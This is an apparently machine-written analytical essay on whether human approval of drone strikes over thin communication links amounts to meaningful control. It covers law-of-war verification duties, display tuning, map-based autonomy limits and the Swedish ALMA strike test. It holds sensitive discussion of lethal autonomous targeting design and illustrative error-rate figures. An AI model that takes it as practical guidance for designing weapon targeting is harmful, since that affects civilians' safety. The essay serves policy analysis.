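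| Wrong nominations in 100 | Share of them that the operator catches | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked | Error rate | Chance that a refusal was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No check | 90 | 10 | 10% | – |
| 10 | Half | 85.5 | 5 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 10 | A tenth | 85.5 | 9 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1 | Half | 94 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 9% |

Real systems will make both silly mistakes, such as labelling a shadow as a launcher, and mistakes caused by good decoys. An operator might catch 90 per cent of the silly mistakes and 10 per cent of the decoys, which is half of all mistakes if the two kinds are equally common. Once an enemy learns what fools the software and builds more of it, decoys cause a larger share of the mistakes and the error rate rises from 5.5 per cent towards 9.5. A peacetime test with ordinary mistakes would therefore overstate how useful the operator would be in a war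 against an enemy who adapts.

The last column may explain how Dunlap's operators learned to approve everything. When the machine is wrong once in 100 times, even a fairly good operator is mistaken in about ten out of eleven refusals. If commanders review refusals afterwards and ask why a real launcher got away, the operator will learn to refuse less. Blocking about ten correct attacks to prevent one wrong one might be acceptable near a school but not against ships in the open ocean.

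Operators check a target better when they have evidence that the software didn't use. A view from another angle could expose a decoy, and so could a heat image showing that a "launcher" has a cold engine, but each extra picture takes as long to send as the first. Intelligence already at headquarters uses no bandwidth. However, the Tomahawk experiment found that people with such intelligence in front of them may still follow the machine.

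### Displays tuned until operators agree

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that the way militaries test systems that propose targets makes the operator's agreement less meaningful. Militaries sensibly test a weapon together with its trained operators. If the combination isn't accurate enough, developers change something, often the screen, the way it presents data, or the training, until operators reliably reach the "right outcome". By then, she argues, they have designed the display to make it easier for the operator to accept the machine's judgment.

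In Davidovic's example, software identifies legitimate targets better than people do, but the testing staff distrust it whenever a target stands next to something that looks like a school bus and isn't one. When the developers remove the misleading object from the display, the staff rightly rely on the software more often. Davidovic doubts that people exercise meaningful control when developers have adjusted their display in this way.

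An engineer could fairly answer that this is good design because the staff now make fewer mistakes, and that taking confusing lights out of a cockpit doesn't give the pilot less control. The disagreement is about whether the tests included cases in which the staff should have distrusted the machine, and how the testers scored those cases.

Suppose 50 test nominations show a launcher with a bus-shaped object beside it. In 49 the object is an army truck, and in one it is a real bus. When operators can see the object, they refuse 40 of the 49 good targets and the one with the bus, so they decide correctly in 10 cases out of 50. When the developers crop the object out, the operators approve everything and are right in 49. The cropped display therefore scores much higher if every mistake counts equally, but a commander who would rather pass up 40 launchers than hit one bus would choose the uncropped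 one. If the test contained no real bus, the cropped display would score 100 per cent and nobody would see the risk of hitting one.

Davidovic's argument is stronger for a slow link, because designers have to cut the picture whether or not they want to influence anyone. An uneasy operator on a fast link can zoom out or look at the raw video, but on a slow link whatever the designers crop stays on the drone. The need to save bytes and the wish to raise test scores both favour cropping, since the Army's compression experiments of 1980 showed that operators recognise vehicles best for the fewest bytes when the view is narrow. In the extreme case, a snapshot would contain only the pixels that contributed most to the software's conclusion, and the operator would see none of the evidence against it.

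Her argument doesn't apply equally to every decision a commander makes. In CODE, her example, developers can tune the display on which the commander confirms a target and accepts the plan of attack. They have less influence over the box on the map, because the commander draws it before the software proposes anything.

Two small changes to testing would help. Testers could plant wrong nominations, including good decoys and real civilian vehicles, and report the share that operators refuse separately from their overall accuracy. This would reveal any display that raised accuracy while lowering that share. The drone could also send the whole scene for a random tenth of its nominations. With a 1-kilobyte crop and a 19-kilobyte scene, this would raise the average snapshot from 1 kilobyte to 2.8, or from 2 seconds to about 6 at 4 kilobits per second. Comparing refusals on crops and whole scenes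 would show what operators miss when they see only the crop.

### A hearing on approval at machine speed

At a hearing of the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that software can shape the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the last one (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether somebody supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

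The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI lists fast kill chains among the results it seeks, and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning how the military works, with current AI as the basis. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Each person now does the work of about 100, so most of the checking that the larger cell might have done either happens in software or doesn't happen.

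A low-bandwidth link can affect Mysyshyn's three conditions differently. It limits information directly, by restricting the size of the picture. It can give people more time, as when an officer has half an hour before the next relay aircraft arrives, or less, as when the contact window is short. The ability to challenge the system depends much more on training, workload and what happens to people who refuse than on the link. Dunlap's operators could reject a bad plan or submit another, but they still accepted wrong ones.

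Headquarters could better judge whether operators check targets by recording how long each snapshot stayed open, whether the operator asked for another view, and how many nominations each operator refused. An operator who approves 200 nominations in a row at three seconds each probably isn't checking them, although a log of approvals alone would show nothing wrong. Keeping these records uses none of the link's bandwidth, because it happens at the operator's end.

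## Whether approval over a thin link counts as human control

Records of how long an operator looked at a picture can show that a check was careless, but not that a careful check was adequate. Lawyers judge adequacy by comparing the decision with an attacker's duties under the law of war, while the ethical debate has centred on whether a person controls the weapon. The two tests can give different answers, because someone can have complete control of a weapon and use it unlawfully.

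### Five judgments that the law requires

Most of the duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal working paper from the University of Exeter, notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. Five duties matter most for an attack over a thin link:

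- Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have (Article 57).
- If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one (Article 50). Article 52 has a similar rule for places such as homes and schools.
- The attacker must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (Articles 51 and 57).
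- The attacker must spare anyone whom they recognise, or should recognise, as out of the fight (Article 41). That includes people who clearly show that they want to surrender and people too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape.
- The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive (Article 57).

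"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include military needs as well as humanitarian ones. These duties all still apply over a thin link, but the link affects how much an attacker can do to meet them. The table shows how far each scheme lets a person carry out each duty.

| Duty | Snapshot approval | Stored approval | Check-in | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Often for a military vehicle, rarely for a person | Only for things that don't move or change use quickly | Only the type of target and the area | As for a snapshot, if the operator looks in time |
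| Resolve doubt | Yes, because an unsure operator can refuse or stay silent | Only doubts the operator had when approving | Only doubts about the mission as a whole | Poorly, because an unsure operator who does nothing permits the attack |
| Weigh civilian harm | Only if the picture shows the surroundings | With time to think, but on old information | For the area in general, not for each attack | As for a snapshot, with less time |
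| Spare those out of the fight | Rarely, because one still shows little of what people are doing | No, because people may surrender or be hurt after the approval | No, unless it happens during a contact | Only with nearly live pictures and a working link |
| Cancel or suspend | Only if the drone accepts an abort after approval | Only if a cancellation arrives before the attack | Yes, after a delay that the expiry limits | Yes, if the message gets through |

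A designer can combine the columns. A drone that needs an operator to approve a snapshot, accepts an abort command and lets each approval expire after two minutes would allow its operators to meet most of these duties when attacking a launcher on an empty road. Sparing people who surrender would remain the weak point, because it depends on watching them until the last seconds before the strike.

Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirming that the weapon is about to strike that same object. In the opening example, the drone's camera gathers the information. The operator can judge its reliability from the snapshot and decide that a missile launcher is a lawful target. But the drone takes a minute to fly in after the reply arrives. Unless the operator gets a second picture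 on the way, even a strict consent scheme leaves the final confirmation to the drone's software.

Verification must also continue until the attack. Sari cites the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, which require current intelligence even for targets on an approved list. The Norwegian manual requires soldiers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. In the relay example, the officer's approval at 14:27 would still establish that a missile launcher is a lawful kind of target, but at 15:10 the drone would need fresh information that the launcher was still there and that nobody had turned the site into a shelter.

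States disagree about how certain an attacker has to be. According to Sari, Britain treats a possible civilian as a civilian only if the doubt is substantial, Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Under the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, attackers should seek more information even when there is only slight doubt, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic. "SA-12, 90 per cent" would meet Norway's standard, if the figure is accurate, but not the commentary's. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do.

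The duty to cancel an attack has a gap that matters for weapons with poor links. It applies when something "becomes apparent", but a drone that can't recognise children won't alert anyone when a child walks up to the launcher. If nobody else is watching, a state could shrink this duty by building weapons that detect less. The duty to do everything feasible should limit that, since a state that could have fitted a better sensor or a small radio may not have done everything feasible. It is less clear whether the law covers earlier decisions about what to buy. Sari cites one lawyer, Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states have to develop the means to gather information, in proportion to their resources.

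### A lone radar and a person in a town

Sari uses two example weapons to show how much verification a machine may end up doing. The first resembles the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, store their signals in the weapon and set how certain it must be before it strikes. The weapon detects a signal, compares it with the stored ones and dives as soon as it confirms a match. It needs little further judgment about what the object is, because the signal itself puts the radar in the target category.

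An operator's approval would add little on that point. A snapshot could still show what is near the radar, which the Harpy can't detect. The surroundings can change, for example when a crew parks a mobile radar beside a school. The snapshot is of little use in an empty desert, where that risk is small. The risk is also small around a warship on the open sea, but there the operator has to distinguish the warship from merchant ships. A ship is large enough to make out in an image of a few kilobytes.

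The second weapon resembles the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. Sari imagines it searching an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranking what it finds and choosing among them. It identifies them by features learned from examples, which civilian vehicles can also have. A snapshot is more useful here than for the Harpy, because the operator may recognise a lorry that the software mistook for a launcher.

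People are a much harder case because their legal status depends on what they are doing. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter gains it by surrendering or by being too badly hurt to fight. Suppose the drone photographs a man with a rifle and the operator approves the attack. At second 50 the man drops the rifle and raises his hands, and at second 97 the drone hits him. The operator judged the picture correctly, but the approval was for attacking a man who was still fighting. Whether the attacker "should" have recognised the surrender depends on the equipment and time the attacker could have used.

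Often the operator couldn't verify the man's status even when the drone took the picture, because a small snapshot that shows the surroundings is too coarse to show whether he is holding a rifle or a shovel. In a town, a man with a long object may well be a builder, so an operator who applied Article 50 honestly would have to refuse most such nominations. If a consent scheme produced many approvals in these cases, that would suggest the operators were treating people of doubtful status as combatants rather than civilians.

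Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports a case in which people chose the place and time of an attack but nobody assessed or approved the individual targets. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. The soldiers may well have been lawful targets, but an instruction to destroy everything makes no exception for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

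### Whether a person has to make the legal judgment

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines may do technical work. Since an autonomous weapon chooses its target after a person switches it on, the ICRC concludes that the person must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike when activating it, for the whole area and time the weapon is active. It therefore wants limits on target types, mission length and area, and a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people directly.

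Sari thinks this position contradicts itself. The duty to verify applies to the particular object the weapon will hit, which isn't yet determined when a person switches the weapon on. If only people may verify targets, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, and the ICRC doesn't claim that. If some can be lawful, the machine must do some of the verifying. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids this. The article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but doesn't prescribe their tools. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level also follows the rule on doubt.

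Sari adds that if people can feasibly verify targets themselves, and do it with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. It may not if waiting for them would forfeit the military advantage. In the opening example, getting an answer takes 37 seconds. If the launcher is parked, that delay does little harm, so the operator should look. If the target is a missile that will land in 40 seconds, the delay could leave too little time to stop it.

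On this reading, a working thin link can create a duty to use it, but only if the operator improves on the machine. That depends on how many wrong nominations the operator catches. A military that never measures how often its operators refuse nominations can't know whether the law requires their approval. Few militaries publish such figures, so Sari's condition is hard to apply.

Proportionality raises the same difficulty as verification, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing which target it is. Sari gives commanders three choices: let the weapon send people what they need to judge the harm, automate the judgment, or program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Few experts think software can weigh lives against military advantage. Breaking off is simpler but would rule out many lawful attacks, since some civilian property is often nearby.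 A thin link makes the first choice possible but adds delay.

Sari notes that a 2021 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute left open how far in advance an attacker may assess an attack, how long that assessment stays valid, and whether somebody must keep it current after switching the weapon on. The law has no equivalent of the expiry times that engineers can attach to a stored approval.

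In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the chair's draft text of 5 June 2026 requires an appropriate level of human judgment and control, but not constant direct control. Earlier that year, several delegations had objected that this idea was too vague and not clearly an existing rule of law. The draft still doesn't specify which tasks a state may leave to the machine.

### Three roles for the person

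The idea behind that draft began as a campaign slogan. Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 called in 2013 for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", according to Wood (2026), a philosophical study of such control. Diplomats later adopted other wording, partly because the phrase had become too political for some states. Moyes's group said little about what made control meaningful, and philosophers and lawyers have been trying to define it since.

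Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules that vary the level of human control with the weapon and its use. They give the person three roles. As a fail-safe, the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As a bearer of accountability, the person can answer in court if the attack turns out to be a crime. As a moral agent, the person, rather than a machine, decides to take a life.

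Approval over a thin link can fulfil each role of human control to a different degree. As a fail-safe, the operator can catch only errors that are visible in the picture, and the worst may lie outside the frame. For accountability, a signed approval identifies the officer but may not be enough to convict, because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. An officer who approved a blurred picture labelled "SA-12" could say they believed it showed a launcher, and a court might then convict nobody. The third role, moral agency, is the hardest to assess. An operator who approves an attack on a vehicle decides that its driver may die, but may have no picture of the driver.

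Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter than most designers of thin-link schemes. By default, they would require a person to pick the target, either alone or from several that the software suggests. Approving a single suggested target would be enough only in exceptions agreed by states, such as for targets planned in advance or in places like deserts and the high seas with no civilians present. For defences that fire only at objects, it might be enough for a person to be able to veto an attack. They reject letting a weapon choose its own targets within a set area and period, unless those limits are so narrow that a person has in effect chosen the target.

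Having the drone send several candidates by default would use more bandwidth. Over a link of 4 kilobits per second, six 10-kilobyte pictures take two minutes to arrive, compared with 20 seconds for one. But the operator would see alternatives and could pick the one furthest from any houses. Article 57 contains a similar duty. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, which an operator can't do when candidates arrive one at a time.

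Some military practice supports requiring a person to choose the target. The British Brimstone missile originally searched for its own targets in an area that the crew had chosen. The rules for the war in Afghanistan didn't allow that, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could aim with a laser. The requirement is weaker politically, because exceptions would need international agreement and the largest military powers have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

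### Limits that people set before launch

Wood argues that a weapon can stay under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it. In Wood's view, requiring control over each attack would in effect be a ban. It would rule out missile defences that have been in use for decades, and arguably munitions that scatter several warheads, because nobody can foresee exactly what each warhead will hit. The deployer can instead exercise control by choosing the time, the place, the types of target and the weapon's limits. For example, a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

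Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when few people drive bulldozers. Suppose a valley holds 20 tanks and, during the day, five working bulldozers. If the weapon attacks them all, one attack in five hits a bulldozer. An operator who must approve each target and catches half of these mistakes reduces that share to 11 per cent. If only one bulldozer in 20 works at night, launching after dark reduces it to about 1 per cent without any link.

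The figures are invented, but they illustrate how limiting the hours when a weapon may attack can prevent more mistakes than approving each picture. Arguments about the operator's final approval tend to miss this. The limit works only while the commander's knowledge of local habits is right. If the front moves and families leave at night with their belongings on tractors, a limit that allows attacks only at night exposes the people it was meant to protect.

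Wood also separates having control from using it well, so control in this sense demands less than it may seem to. A thermostat stays under its owner's control even if the owner forgets that a sick visitor needs a warmer room, and a person who fires blindly into the air controls the rifle, though criminally. This definition is reasonable, but showing that a weapon meets it does little to show that the weapon is used well. A commander who lets a drone attack vehicles across a whole province for a day controls it but has judged almost nothing about the people it may kill.

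Wood sets some strict conditions, which exclude weapons that keep learning during a mission, assume that armies act in good faith, and require more precautions as the time and distance between launch and strike grow. The last condition also suits approvals over a thin link, since an approval that takes an hour to arrive was given well before the strike.

Davidovic doubts that operators with carefully tuned displays exercise much control. She also sees no significant moral difference between picking out one target and drawing a box and describing the targets inside it, if the data are equally good in both cases. In her example, a man in enemy territory wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and approaches a friendly base. An operator could identify him by those facts, or a defence system could look for anyone who matches them. She asks what moral reason there is to add an operator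 if the system works as well without one.

Her point is strong for the thinnest links. An operator who receives only "SA-12, 90 per cent" and approves it knows no more about the object than somebody who approved all SA-12s in the area that morning. Unless the operator has other sources, the only advantage of the approval is that it comes later.

How much approving a target from a picture differs from approving a description depends mostly on whether the data are equally good. A description can contain only the reasons its author thought of. A man who fits every part of Davidovic's description may also be waving a white shirt, and an operator who sees him can act on that without a rule about shirts. The operator loses this advantage if the picture is too coarse to show the shirt, so the difference depends partly on the bandwidth.

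A box also makes mistakes more likely to cluster. Suppose an operator picks 20 targets separately, with a 5 per cent chance of error on each. On average one is wrong, and the chance that ten or more are wrong is almost zero. If one description covers all 20 and has a 5 per cent chance of fitting none of them, the average is still one error, but one time in 20, all 20 attacks hit the wrong target. Two methods with the same error rate can therefore carry very different risks of a massacre, which seems to me a moral difference even if the intentions are identical.

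### Putting the decision into the map

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, would move the human decision to a map. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that approving each attack requires a link, time and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has removed all three. Somebody who approves a machine's targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". His alternative would work roughly as follows:

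1. Before launch, staff divide the battlefield into cells. The commander gives each cell a risk level, a limit on the drone's autonomy and a time window.
2. The drone carries the map, a clock and a certified rating of how well it handles each type of target.
3. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, the drone may attack vehicles by itself from 14:00 to 15:00.
4. When it crosses into a cell with a hospital, the limit drops. A drone with a lower rating now needs a person's approval.
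5. At 15:00 the window closes, and the drone goes into its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new map.

None of this requires a message during the flight. The commander also decides at a human pace, and each boundary has an author, a time and an expiry. After a mistaken attack, investigators can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the drone's rating was justified. Armies already use kill boxes and no-fire areas in a similar way, so the staff work would be familiar.

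The map ages, however, just as an approval does, and usually for longer. Suppose the commander marks 50 cells as empty, and civilians enter each one at random about once every ten hours. The formula for the ageing of an approval gives the following:

| Age of the information | Chance that civilians have entered a given cell | Cells they have entered, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 5 |
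| 3 hours | 26% | 13 |
| 6 hours | 45% | 23 |
| 12 hours | 70% | 35 |

After an hour, the chance that nobody has entered any of the 50 cells is less than 1 per cent. With a snapshot that is 97 seconds old, the chance that a civilian has entered the cell since it was taken is about 0.3 per cent. The snapshot covers far less ground, but it shows the area that the drone is about to hit. Carey concedes that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work".

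Smaller cells describe the ground better, but they are harder to use when jamming makes the drone unsure of its position. If the error grows by 100 metres a minute, as in the earlier example, and the neighbouring cells are all off limits, the drone can use 64 per cent of a cell one kilometre wide after one minute, 25 per cent after two and a half, and none after five. It can still use 64 per cent of a cell five kilometres wide after five minutes, but in most of Europe a square that size contains a village. Carey would certify a drone for a cell only if its position error is within what the cell can tolerate. That is the right rule, but it would exclude cheap drones from most small cells.

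Someone also has to draw the map. Carey cites a zone 25 kilometres deep in which drones make movement nearly suicidal. Along 20 kilometres of front, that zone contains 500 cells of one square kilometre. Classifying them at a minute each takes more than eight hours, so renewing the map every six hours would keep two officers busy full time. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI, provided that people decide. But a commander who signs such a map in ten minutes spends 1.2 seconds on each cell, so the laundering that Carey objects to would happen when the commander approves the map instead of the target.

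Carey also overstates the case against requiring approval for each attack. He writes that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. But when each attack needs approval, the drone holds fire if the link fails, so with jamming the attacker loses a target and civilians are no worse off. His objection applies much more to hasty approvals than to broken links.

A thin link is also enough to update the map. A cell number, a new limit and an expiry time fit in about 7 bytes. Updating all 50 cells, with a 64-byte signature, takes 414 bytes, or less than a second at 4 kilobits per second. A full second at that rate would carry only a twentieth of a snapshot. If a column of refugees enters cell 17, the commander can close that cell with 71 bytes. This is the best argument I can find for keeping some link to a weapon that could operate without one.

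The two methods can be combined. If one nomination in ten falls in a high-risk cell and only those need a picture, ten nominations take 20 seconds of the link instead of 200. The operator can spend more time on the high-risk target, but nobody sees the other nine. Under Sari's reading of the law, the map already establishes which types of target are lawful and roughly how many civilians to expect, but the software still has to verify each of those nine objects. Relying on software for this is easier to defend when the targets are launchers in empty country than when they are people, wherever they are.

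### The Swedish strike test

A drone in Sweden has already attacked a target within limits that people had set. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a strike in which the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. According to 24 Канал, the test took place over a range in January 2026. BAE Systems' ALMA drone, running Scaleout's software, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People pressed the button to start, the link stayed up throughout, and a standby pilot never had to step in.

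Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives the engineering details of what appears to be the same winter strike demonstration at Karlskoga. However, it names a different airframe, lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, and doesn't mention a map. The drone used each vehicle's known size and its size in the image to calculate its distance, and averaged several sightings to locate it to within one or two metres. A formula then scored the targets, and the drone pursued the one with the highest score. If it lost sight of the vehicle, it flew to the last known position and resumed the pursuit when it recognised the target again.

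People influenced which vehicle the drone attacked by choosing the criteria for the ranking. Scaleout says that targets vary in the type of object, the number of sightings and the software's confidence, but it doesn't mention the civilians nearby. A commander who has to choose the target that endangers civilians least would also need to know about them. When the drone continues its pursuit after losing sight of a vehicle, a similar vehicle near the last known position might not be the same one. The Norwegian manual addresses this problem for people.

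The demonstration is good evidence that a small drone can find, rank and hit a vehicle on a range with no operator involved in the pursuit. It is weak evidence that limits on area and time can control what the drone attacks, because none of the accounts describes a target outside the boundary that the drone had to leave alone, or a time window that closed during the flight. A more useful test would be to park the highest-scoring vehicle 50 metres outside the boundary, jam the drone's satellite navigation, and see whether the drone still attacked it.
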